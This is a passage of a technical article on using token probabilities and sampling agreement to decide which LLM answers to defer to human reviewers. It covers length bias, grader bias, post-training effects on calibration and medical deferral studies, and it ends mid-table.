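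Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length gives "grams" and "the" equal influence on the score. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls this division an ad hoc solution and describes TokenSAR, an alternative that takes a weighted average of the token log-probabilities. Each token's weight depends on how much the answer's meaning changes when that token is left out.

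A related method, MARS, combines equal weights with weights for importance. According to *LUMOS* (2026), MARS estimates a phrase's importance by masking it and measuring the change in a correctness score. Suppose each set of weights contributes half, and the dose gets half of the importance weight in the 50-token answer. The dose's weight then rises from 0.02 to 0.26, and the answer's score falls from 0.95 to 0.55, low enough to send the answer to a pharmacist.

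*TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Score | Multilingual reading (MLQA) | Arithmetic | Trivia | Common misconceptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Length-normalized | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Lowest token | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
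| TokenSAR | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| MARS | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| TRACE | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| TRACE+ | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Compared with plain length normalization, TokenSAR and MARS helped most on arithmetic, where one number can decide whether an answer is right. One number can also decide whether an answer about a dose is right.

TRACE, the researchers' own method, detects places where uncertainty is concentrated. One of its components is the highest uncertainty in any short stretch of tokens. Another is the total surprise divided by a power of the length, which allows a compromise between the sum and the average. TRACE+ fits a set of such features, including the answer's length, to graded answers. Xu and colleagues found that, among answers with similar average uncertainty, those with a sharp local spike were wrong more often,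 so averaging hides useful information in real answers, as it does in the dose example.

A simpler method is to score only the tokens that contain the answer, as Alves and Vermeersch did. *Probability is Not Enough* points out that the product of the selected tokens' probabilities still depends on how many tokens there are, but that count can vary little in a field that holds only a number of grams.

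### When the grader marks down long answers

In Xu and colleagues' comparison, about three-quarters of the sum's average lead over the length-normalized score came from MLQA. The model's longer answers may really have been worse, but a score that is lower for long answers would also look good if the grading software wrongly marked long answers as incorrect.

ROUGE-L, a common grading measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and in a reference, allowing gaps. The usual version, F1, doubles the number of words in that series and divides by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose the reference is "4 grams per day" and the grader accepts any answer that scores at least 0.5, a threshold several studies have used.

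| Answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Grade | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grams per day | 1.00 | Right | Right |
| A healthy adult can take up to 4 grams per day, spread over several doses | 0.42 | Wrong | Right |
| 8 grams per day | 0.75 | Right | Wrong |

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied how such errors affect comparisons between confidence scores. They proved that random grading errors are fairly harmless. Let *a* be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and *b* the share graded wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the confidence score, their result simplifies to

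measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.71 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.64. Both values move toward chance, but the higher one stays higher whenever *a* and *b* add up to more than one.

The formula fails when the grader's errors are related to the confidence score. If a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, with 25 right in each group, a score that simply gives short answers more confidence has a true AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. If the grader wrongly rejects 20 of the 25 correct long answers and makes no other errors, it accepts 25 short answers and five long ones, and rejects 25 short answers and 45 long ones. Measured against those grades, the same score has an AUROC of 0.74. A score that gave long answers more confidence would be equally uninformative but would appear worse than chance.

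Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven grading measures, using four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the methods changed with the grading measure. Counting an answer's tokens or characters looked competitive when the measure compared words or numerical representations of the text, but came last when a language model judged whether the answer was right.

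Four people then graded each of 450 answers. The language-model judges' grades matched theirs most closely, so Santilli and colleagues recommend using such judges after checking them against human grades on the task at hand. Their evidence comes from models with about 7 billion parameters that answered in one brief sentence.

Text length can bias model-based graders too. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined one to five consecutive segments of error-free translation and scored the results with six automatic measures. All six gave the five-segment passages lower scores in all ten languages. Scores from a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 1.8 to 8.6 points out of 100. Supplying a reference translation reduced the effect but did not remove it.

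The bias can also favor longer answers. When Zhang and colleagues compared shorter and longer translations of the same text that human annotators had rated equal, a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the longer one about 58% to 59% of the time. A hospital that uses software to grade its past answers should therefore have pharmacists check a sample of short and long answers before it trusts the resulting AUROC.

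### Subtracting the effect of length

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, propose a correction that works with any existing score. They fit a straight line to past answers, with length on one axis and uncertainty on the other, and then measure how far each new answer lies from the line:

expected uncertainty = α × length + β

corrected uncertainty = actual uncertainty − expected uncertainty

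If uncertainty is the negative sum of log-probabilities and the fit gives an α of 0.02 and a β of 0.05, the expected uncertainty of a 50-token answer is 1.05. The steady answer of that length has an uncertainty of 1.01, so its corrected value is −0.04. The answer with the doubtful dose has an uncertainty of 2.80, so its corrected value is 1.75. At 200 tokens, the corrected values are −0.01 for the steady answer and 0.25 for the doubtful one. After this correction, a single threshold of 0.2 would release both steady answers and defer both doubtful ones.

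In real answers, the line removes the trend in average uncertainty, but the spread around it can still grow with length. If the surprises at different tokens were independent and equally variable, the spread at 200 tokens would be more than six times the spread at five. A corrected value of 0.25 might then be unusual for a short answer but ordinary for a long one.

Vashurin and colleagues tested the correction on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Before correction, uncertainty based on the product rose with length on every task. Perplexity, which already divides by length, fell as answers got longer, which made them look safer. The table shows how much the correction improved each score's ability to pick out poor answers for rejection, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

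| Task | Quality measure | Average gain, product | Average gain, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | COMET | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Translation | MetricX | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| Summaries | AlignScore | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Math word problems | Correct final answer | 0.00 | +0.09 |

The correction's effect varied widely around the averages. When Llama 3.1 8B translated Finnish into English, the correction raised the product from 0.19 to 0.47 on the COMET measure. Perplexity stayed at 0.52, so using it was still better than correcting the product. In a few other cases the correction made the score slightly worse.

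For translation, the correction removes the whole length trend, because Vashurin and colleagues found that quality hardly changed with length. But they judged quality with automatic measures, and Zhang and colleagues' results show that such measures can themselves be biased by length.

On the math problems, longer solutions were wrong more often, so the researchers fitted a second line, for quality against length, and used it to put that trend back into the score. The product gained nothing from this correction because it was already lower for longer solutions. Perplexity had given longer solutions higher confidence, and the correction raised its result from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma 2 9B.

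The second line requires graded answers. Without them, an operator can remove the length trend but cannot tell how much of it was useful.

### When length is a sign of difficulty

A long answer can contain more claims, and each claim can be wrong. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with one claim has a 98% chance of being entirely right, and an answer with ten claims has an 82% chance. A hospital that considers an answer unsafe if any part of it is wrong should have less confidence in the longer one. Greetings and repeated sentences add tokens without adding this risk, so token count only partly reflects it.

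How well answer length predicts correctness depends heavily on the task. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models and graded only the final answers, by exact match, which largely prevents long wording from lowering the grade. When longer outputs were treated as less likely to be right, length alone had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.97 on open-ended math and between 0.52 and 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi attributes the difference to the format, because harder math problems need longer solutions, while multiple-choice outputs vary less in length. For models trained to write out their reasoning, *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that length remains informative even after adjusting for problem difficulty.

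Length also transferred poorly between tasks. For all eight models, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other question sets than on the math set that Althoubi used for fitting. A rule that gives long answers less confidence might work for questions about drug interactions but fail for questions about appointments.

Other signals can predict errors because they track answer length. For one model, a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" predicted errors on math problems with an AUROC of 0.81. Longer solutions contained more of these words, and after Althoubi removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

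Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) show in *U-Space* how to check for the effect of answer length. They tested three models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each model and benchmark, they sorted the answers into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group, and averaged the results.

| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.69 | 0.52 |
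| Average log-probability | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| TokUR, which runs the model five times | 0.70 | 0.60 |

TokUR looked best at first, but much of its advantage came from answer length, which takes no extra computation to measure. The average log-probability lost little when length was accounted for, so most of its information did not come from length.

This test shows whether a score adds information beyond length, but an operator can still use length in the gate. Doing so should help if long answers to the hospital's own questions are wrong more often and this relationship holds for new cases. The hospital can check by comparing the retained error rates of short and long answers, as it would for questions about adults and children. If only the long answers are wrong too often, it can release the short ones and either set a higher threshold for the long ones or send them all to a pharmacist.

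## What training after pretraining and written reasoning do to the score

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known measurement of how post-training affects token probabilities. On part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the calibration error of the probabilities the model gave to the answer options was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

The average gap of 7 points comes from the easiest case, a one-letter answer, where neither wording nor length can distort the score and the model writes no reasoning first. A hospital's message service has none of these advantages. It also has little choice but to use a post-trained model, because a base model only continues text and does not reliably follow instructions.

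### Sampled answers before and after post-training

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory on free-text answers in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered school math, competition math, trivia and obscure facts. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with written reasoning before the answer. They measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that had the most common meaning, so the results may not apply to the likelihood of a single string.

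Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, as the theory predicts. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. When post-trained models were miscalibrated, they were usually overconfident.

One comparison tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and that second version after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. Imitation training uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, which would explain why it harmed calibration less.

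But imitation training can worsen calibration. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on example conversations and tested them on multiple-choice questions in dozens of languages. In the worst case, the calibration error of Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.05 to 0.32, while its accuracy rose only from 33% to 37%. The effect depended on the model and the test. On a harder exam, Mistral 7B's error fell slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13.

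The two findings are compatible. Cross-entropy rewards calibration on text like the training text, and a set of mostly English conversations contains little information about exam questions in Yoruba. An operator whose cases differ from the examples used in post-training cannot assume that imitating those examples has preserved the model's calibration.

In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, written reasoning had the opposite effect on base models, making them underconfident on math problems. Suppose 30 of 50 written solutions reach the right number and the other 20 reach different wrong numbers. The most common answer is right, but its share, which is the model's confidence, is only 0.60. If most questions follow this pattern, a confidence of 0.60 goes with an accuracy near 100%. The same base models were well calibrated on math when they had to answer immediately, so the subject did not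 cause the underconfidence. Post-trained models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on school math and overconfident on competition problems.

### How reward concentrates probability

Suppose that a model cannot tell certain questions apart, and option A is the right answer to 60% of them. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.60. Now suppose training instead pays one point for each right answer. If the model chooses A with probability p, its expected reward is

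0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p

A model that maximizes the reward always writes A, with a token probability of 1.00, and is wrong 40% of the time.

The most common algorithm for training on such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

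If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer has one of −1.73. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It stops only when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, because their advantages are then all zero.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains that DPO can also sharpen probabilities. DPO's loss depends on how much training has raised the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's. If people always prefer the same answer, the loss keeps falling as that ratio grows, even when the answer already has a high probability.

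Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that reward for correctness drives a model to put all its probability on a single right answer. But any mixture of right answers earns the same reward, so the reward allows this collapse but does not require it. In practice it often happens, at least in part. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A clinician would consider both, but a model trained to give one right answer may name the same diagnosis every time. Sampling agreement would then be high as well, so it would not warn the clinician either.

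### Lost calibration and lost ranking

An operator can use a set of graded answers to repair lost calibration, but not to recover a lost ranking. Calibration can sometimes be repaired even without graded answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a base model to adjust a post-trained model's confidence. The method cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21% to 7%. For a Llama model trained by imitation and DPO, it cut the error on medical exam questions from 25% to 5%.

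On multiple-choice questions, a post-trained model's probabilities can still help rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 post-trained chat models on five sets of questions. The models consistently gave their chosen letter too high a probability. More accurate models were no better calibrated, but they ranked their answers better. Average AUROC rose from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87% right. The study did not include base models, so it cannot show how much post-training reduced ranking ability.

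Ma and colleagues measured both properties before and after using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, on math problems. They computed a token-based confidence score for its answers to five sets of competition and exam problems.

| Problems | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85% → 90% | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.74 → 0.73 |
| AIME 2024 | 28% → 43% | 0.46 → 0.37 | 0.75 → 0.74 |
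| AIME 2025 | 20% → 29% | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| AMC 2023 | 63% → 76% | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| AMC 2024 | 49% → 64% | 0.33 → 0.26 | 0.76 → 0.69 |
| Average | 49% → 60% | 0.31 → 0.26 | 0.78 → 0.75 |

Calibration error fell on every set, although the paper is about calibration getting worse. It fell mainly because accuracy rose toward a confidence that was already too high. Ranking got slightly worse on four of the five sets. The sets are small (AIME has 30 problems a year), so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

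Average confidence on AIME 2024 also rose during training, from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. With an accuracy of 43%, an average confidence of 0.98 implies a calibration error of at least 0.55, but the table reports 0.37. The two measurements probably used different versions of the score, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its exact size.

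### The conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why it is hard to improve accuracy and calibration in the same training run. They compare two gradients, the direction of change to the model that raises its accuracy and the one that reduces its calibration error. These directions partly oppose each other when the model is overconfident and its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

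Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question, with a confidence of 0.70 when right and 0.60 when wrong. Its average confidence is 0.64. If training raises its accuracy to 50% without changing those two scores, the average rises to 0.65, because more answers have the higher score. If the model is overconfident, correcting that requires lowering its confidence, which conflicts with the goal of raising accuracy.

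However, the gap between confidence and accuracy in this example has shrunk from 0.24 to 0.15. The proof produces a conflict because it assumes that the accuracy that confidence should match is fixed, when training is raising it. The proof also leaves out the sharpening of individual answers. If training also raised the two scores to 0.90 and 0.88, the average would be 0.89 and the gap 0.39. Whether calibration error rises or falls therefore depends on whether confidence or accuracy grows faster, which may be why some published measurements show a rise and others a fall.

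*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO in effect increases the average margin by which right answers exceed wrong ones in length-normalized log-probability. AUROC, which measures ranking, depends on how often right answers score higher, not by how much. If the right answer leads by 0.1 in each of ten pairs, the average margin is 0.1 and the AUROC is 1. If training then changes five of the margins to 0.5 and the other five to −0.1, the average doubles to 0.2 but the AUROC falls to 0.5.

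In Wang and colleagues' experiments, AUROC fell steadily during GRPO training while accuracy rose. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of only 0.54 on AIME 2025, counting only comparisons between right and wrong answers to the *same* question. Without that restriction, Ma and colleagues' table gives 0.74 for the same exam. A gate mostly compares different questions, and some of its usefulness comes from recognizing hard ones. The gap between the two figures is consistent with a score that still separates hard questions from easy ones but barely separates good attempts from bad ones at the same question. The models differed too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

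### What the score means after written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning, or *trace*, before the final answer. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the traces the model might have written:

P(answer | question) = sum over traces of P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

A gate that scores only the final answer sees the last factor, for the one trace that the model happened to write.

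Suppose a parent asks for a single dose of paracetamol for a child who weighs 44 pounds, and the rule is 15 mg per kilogram. In 70% of its traces, the model converts the weight to 20 kg and arrives at 300 mg. In the other 30%, it takes the weight as 44 kg and arrives at 660 mg. In both cases the trace already contains the dose, so the model copies it into the answer with a probability of 0.99. The probability of 660 mg across all traces is about 0.30, but the gate uses the 0.99 and releases an overdose. No threshold can separate the two doses, because they have the same score.

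This matches findings from real traces. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five reasoning models on five benchmarks and found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work showing that once a trace contains an error, later steps tend to build on it.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested how written reasoning affects confidence scores in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches, and the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as the reasoning approached that conclusion, and ended higher than when the model answered directly.

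Across four sets of images and questions, confidence scores based on the answer's tokens ranked answers well when the models answered directly. When the same models reasoned first, the ranking got substantially worse, even where accuracy improved. It worsened more in a model trained to reason than in one prompted to reason. Longer reasoning traces had lower confidence on average, so trace length did not cause the decline.

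Sampling agreement stayed reliable and often improved, because each new sample starts with a new trace. In the paracetamol example, about three of ten samples would give 660 mg, which would reveal the disagreement. Averaging the token likelihoods of those ten answers would not reveal it, because each answer is nearly certain given its own trace and the average would still be 0.99. Sampling agreement would also fail if the model misread the weight in nearly every trace.

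Welch and colleagues studied open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the effect may be smaller in larger models that answer in text. Token scores are often unavailable for the strongest reasoning models. Even when they are available, a score tested on direct answers may not work once the model reasons first.

### Training the token probabilities back into shape

Some fixes change the token probabilities, so a gate can keep using the same score. The simplest is *label smoothing*. During imitation training, it lowers the target for the observed token from 1 to roughly 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the alternatives, so training no longer pushes the token's probability toward 1. In the experiment where Gemma's calibration error rose from 0.05 to 0.32, smoothing kept it at 0.04 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

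After reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate examples that included correct solutions it had written itself. Averaged over seven tasks, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88 and calibration error fell from 0.16 to 0.03. Accuracy on a set of school math problems rose from 92.5% to almost 95% when the model trained on its own solutions, but fell to 83% when it trained on the problems' original solutions.

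That result only partly shows that training can fix token scores. On four of the tasks, the confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. On the other three, which required free-text answers, the researchers considered the answer's token probabilities unsuitable as a confidence score, so they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The training examples covered all seven tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

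Wang and colleagues changed the reinforcement learning itself with a method called CAPO, which gives most weight to pairs in which the wrong answer has a higher likelihood than the right one, or nearly as high a one. CAPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC on AIME 2025 from 0.54 to 0.79, with accuracy similar to GRPO's. When the model could abstain below a confidence threshold, its remaining answers were more accurate than the GRPO model's at any given coverage. This result is more relevant to a deferral gate than a comparison of answers to the same question.

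### Training a new confidence signal

Other methods leave the answer's token probabilities alone and train the model to report its confidence separately. One called RLCR, by Damani and colleagues, pays one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence:

reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the weight on the penalty matters. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and reports that as its confidence. Its expected penalty is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21, so its expected reward is 0.09. If the designers doubled the penalty, the expected reward would be −0.12. The model could then do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues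 prove which rewards avoid this problem, and RLCR's is one of them.

Fan and colleagues developed a method without this kind of sampled report. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), they reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has answered and written an analysis of what might be wrong, software reads the relative probability of the two tokens:

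confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

CREDO trains this number directly toward a blend of the answer's correctness and the average correctness of the model's other attempts at the question. It uses the token probabilities of a judgment about the answer, not those of the answer's own words.

The table compares each method with GRPO training alone. CAPO was tested on AIME 2025 and the others on several sets of math problems. The "before" figures for RLCR and CREDO are based on the GRPO model's stated confidence. CCGSPG is another method that changes GRPO to account for token-based confidence.

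| Method | What the gate reads | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO | Answer's token probabilities | 0.54 → 0.79 (same question) | – | Similar |
| CCGSPG | Answer's token probabilities | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.26 → 0.23 | 60% → 58% |
| RLCR | Stated confidence | 0.53 → 0.75 | 0.37 → 0.14 | 57% → 57% |
| CREDO | Reserved token pair | 0.82 → 0.93 | 0.17 → 0.09 | 72% → 75% |

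RLCR's improvement looks large because the GRPO model's stated confidence was so poor. The same model's token probabilities already had an AUROC of 0.75 in Ma and colleagues' tests. Compared with those, RLCR improved calibration but not ranking, and an operator could also have improved calibration by recalibrating the token probabilities.

The results also vary between research groups. Ma and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.13 and no loss of accuracy for their method, DCPO, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. When Fan and colleagues trained the same model with DCPO three times, its average calibration error was 0.22, no better than the 0.20 for GRPO, although its ranking improved.

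CREDO has the best results for a strict gate. If the model releases the more confident half of its math answers, 1.4% of the released answers are wrong, compared with 7.3% when using the GRPO model's stated confidence. If reviewers catch every error they see, releasing that half is better than reviewing it as long as one missed error is less bad than having to do about 71 reviews. With the GRPO model, the limit is about 14 reviews. On programming problems, the error rates were 11.5% for CREDO and 20.3% for GRPO, both too high for serious decisions.

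CREDO also gives the operator finer control over the deferral threshold. On the math problems, the reserved tokens allowed 372 thresholds, while the GRPO model's stated confidence took so few distinct values that it allowed only 21.

An operator may not need to retrain the whole model. Fan and colleagues attached a small classifier to a GRPO-trained model to predict whether each answer was right, and it reached an AUROC of 0.90 on math. An earlier, similar classifier from Ma and colleagues reached only about 0.58, and they concluded that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representation. But their classifier used only statistics about the generated tokens. The better result suggests that the model's internal state can still contain useful information about correctness when the token probabilities no longer do.

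Puri and colleagues address collapsed answers differently, by training a model to list several answers, each with a stated confidence. On a set of medical cases, 77% of the diagnoses it listed were acceptable, compared with 65% of those sampled from a model trained with RLCR to give one answer. But its first choice was right less often than the single-answer model's, 43% of the time compared with 55%. Such a list might be more useful to a clinician who reviews every case than to a gate that has to release a single answer.

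### A new threshold for every model version

A threshold is therefore specific to the model the operator set it for. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that on MMLU, GPT-4o Mini gave 45.7% of its answers a confidence of exactly 1.0, compared with 22.7% for GPT-4o and 0.1% for Llama 3.1 405B. A gate that released only answers with a confidence of 1.0 would release almost half of GPT-4o Mini's answers but almost none of Llama's.

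A more accurate model can let more errors through. In the hospital's record, the old model got 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a gate at 0.95 released 500 answers, 30 of them wrong. Suppose a new version gets only 100 wrong but has much higher scores, so that 950 answers pass the same gate and 70 wrong ones reach patients, up from 30. If a missed error costs as much as 20 reviews, the total cost rises from the equivalent of 1,100 reviews to 1,450, compared with 1,000 for reviewing every answer.

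None of these studies followed a working gate through a model update, so nobody has measured how often this happens. But the experiments show that another round of post-training can change the scores, their ranking or both, and an operator can't tell from a provider's announcement of higher accuracy whether either has changed. The operator should therefore recheck the threshold after every update, and after switching written reasoning on or off, since that changes what the answer's probability means.

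The hospital can reuse a fixed set of patients' questions to check the new model, but it needs new scores, and pharmacists have to grade the new answers because some will differ from the old model's. They should then check the error rate among the answers that the gate would release, and check the rate of dangerous errors separately. If the error rate is too high, a new threshold may be enough, but only if the new scores still rank the answers well. Until these checks are complete, the hospital should send every answer from the new model to a pharmacist or keep using the old model.

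## Retrospective tests of escalation in medicine and content moderation

Researchers have also tested escalation in medicine and content moderation by running a new model on old cases with known answers. They score each of the model's answers and apply a threshold to the scores. They then count the wrong answers that the threshold would have let through and the cases that it would have sent to a person.

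No one reviews the deferred cases in these tests, so researchers assume that a reviewer would correct every error. They count an answer as wrong if it disagrees with the recorded label. Some researchers also choose the confidence threshold on the same cases they use to report results, which makes deferral look more effective than it would be on new cases.

A gate can greatly reduce the number of errors released and still leave many among the predictions it accepts. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) tested a gate that used a separate verification step instead of token probabilities. The gate accepted 72% of a system's predictions and cut the number of wrong predictions released by 60%, but about 564 of the accepted predictions, or 15.6%, were still wrong. According to the paper, these results do not establish any benefit to a clinical workflow.

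### One letter on a medical exam

Token scores have done best on multiple-choice exams. For *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in mid-2024 on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to reply with the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. They compared this stated confidence with the probability of the letter's token.

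| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter's probability | Share right above the threshold | Share of all errors above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 17% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 27% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 37% |

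The last two columns use the letter's probability, which ranked answers better than stated confidence did for all nine models and tended to work best for the most accurate ones. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. For every 1,000 questions, its gate would release about 717 answers, 14 of them wrong, and send 283 to a reviewer, 96 of them wrong. The released answers would be 98% correct, but that figure doesn't show that about one in eight of the model's errors would be released.

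Bentegeac and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize the share of right answers released minus the share of wrong answers released. This treats releasing 1% of the wrong answers as being as bad as reviewing 1% of the right ones. GPT-4o gave about eight right answers for every wrong one, so its threshold is the best choice only if missing an error is about nine times as bad as reviewing an answer. A hospital worried about dangerous errors would need a stricter threshold, but GPT-4o's already rounds to 100%, so the 13% of its errors that scored above the threshold had probabilities very close to one.

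These results are for a single token. When the researchers used the perplexity of the whole reply, ranking got worse for every model, and the AUROC for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.84 to 0.77. The reply included the template's fixed words and the stated confidence, so its perplexity partly measured how predictable those were. Bentegeac and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to free-text answers.

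The AUROC was lower when models had to name a diagnosis. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* used the perplexity of each diagnosis, given the case, to separate correct suggestions from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.67. The comparison with exam gates is loose, because that study scored several candidate diagnoses per case rather than one answer per question.

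Language also mattered. On exam questions from mainland China, the letter's probability had an AUROC of only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. A hospital that tested such a model in English could not assume the gate would work for patients who write in Chinese.

### Simulated patients

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) used a test closer to a doctor's work than exam questions are, because the model had to find out the facts it needed for a diagnosis. One language model played the doctor, and another played the patient using the records of real patients at a Boston hospital. The doctor model asked questions, ordered tests and scans, and had up to ten turns to reach one diagnosis. The main test covered 551 cases of seven conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism.

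The doctor in the main tests was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. It went through each case five times, from the first complaint to the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues then computed two main scores:

- The token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the diagnosis's tokens, averaged over the five runs.
- The consistency score is a graded form of sampling agreement. Software converts each diagnosis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how similar each pair is, and averages the results.

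Suppose four runs end in a diagnosis of appendicitis and one in diverticulitis, and the software gives those two diagnoses a similarity of 0.5. Six of the ten pairs of runs match exactly and four have a similarity of 0.5, so the consistency score is 0.80.

The model diagnosed 499 of the 551 cases correctly. The table compares the two scores, each with a threshold from the study.

| | Token score, at least 0.98 | Consistency, at least 0.90 |
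|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.747 | 0.860 |
| Cases released | 124 (22.5%) | 272 (49.4%) |
| Wrong diagnoses released | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy of released cases | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| Cases sent to a doctor | 427 | 279 |

Both gates let three errors through, but the token score would have required 148 more reviews. No threshold the researchers tried on the token score reached 98.9% accuracy.

Combining the scores would have helped little in the high-consistency cases, where it matters most. Accuracy in those cases was 99% to 100% whether the token score was high or low. The token score added useful information mainly when the runs disagreed, and a strict gate would send those cases to a doctor anyway.

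As with written reasoning, the token score measures only how predictable the diagnosis is given the conversation that led to it. In a new run, the model can ask different questions. Zhang and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.01, which allows almost no deliberate randomness, so the disagreements between runs probably grew from small differences early in the conversation.

### What repeated runs cost

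Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one. If the token score needed only one run per case, the consistency score would take 2,204 extra runs to avoid 148 reviews, or about 15 per review. That may be worthwhile if it spares a doctor's time, but it could still be impractical if the runs must happen one after another while a patient waits.

In the study, the token score was also averaged over five runs, so it did not save compute. A score from a single run would take less compute but would probably be noisier, so its AUROC might be below 0.747.

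The number of runs also changed which cases the gate released. With the consistency threshold fixed at 0.90, the results were:

| Runs per case | Cases released | Wrong diagnoses released |
|---|---|---|
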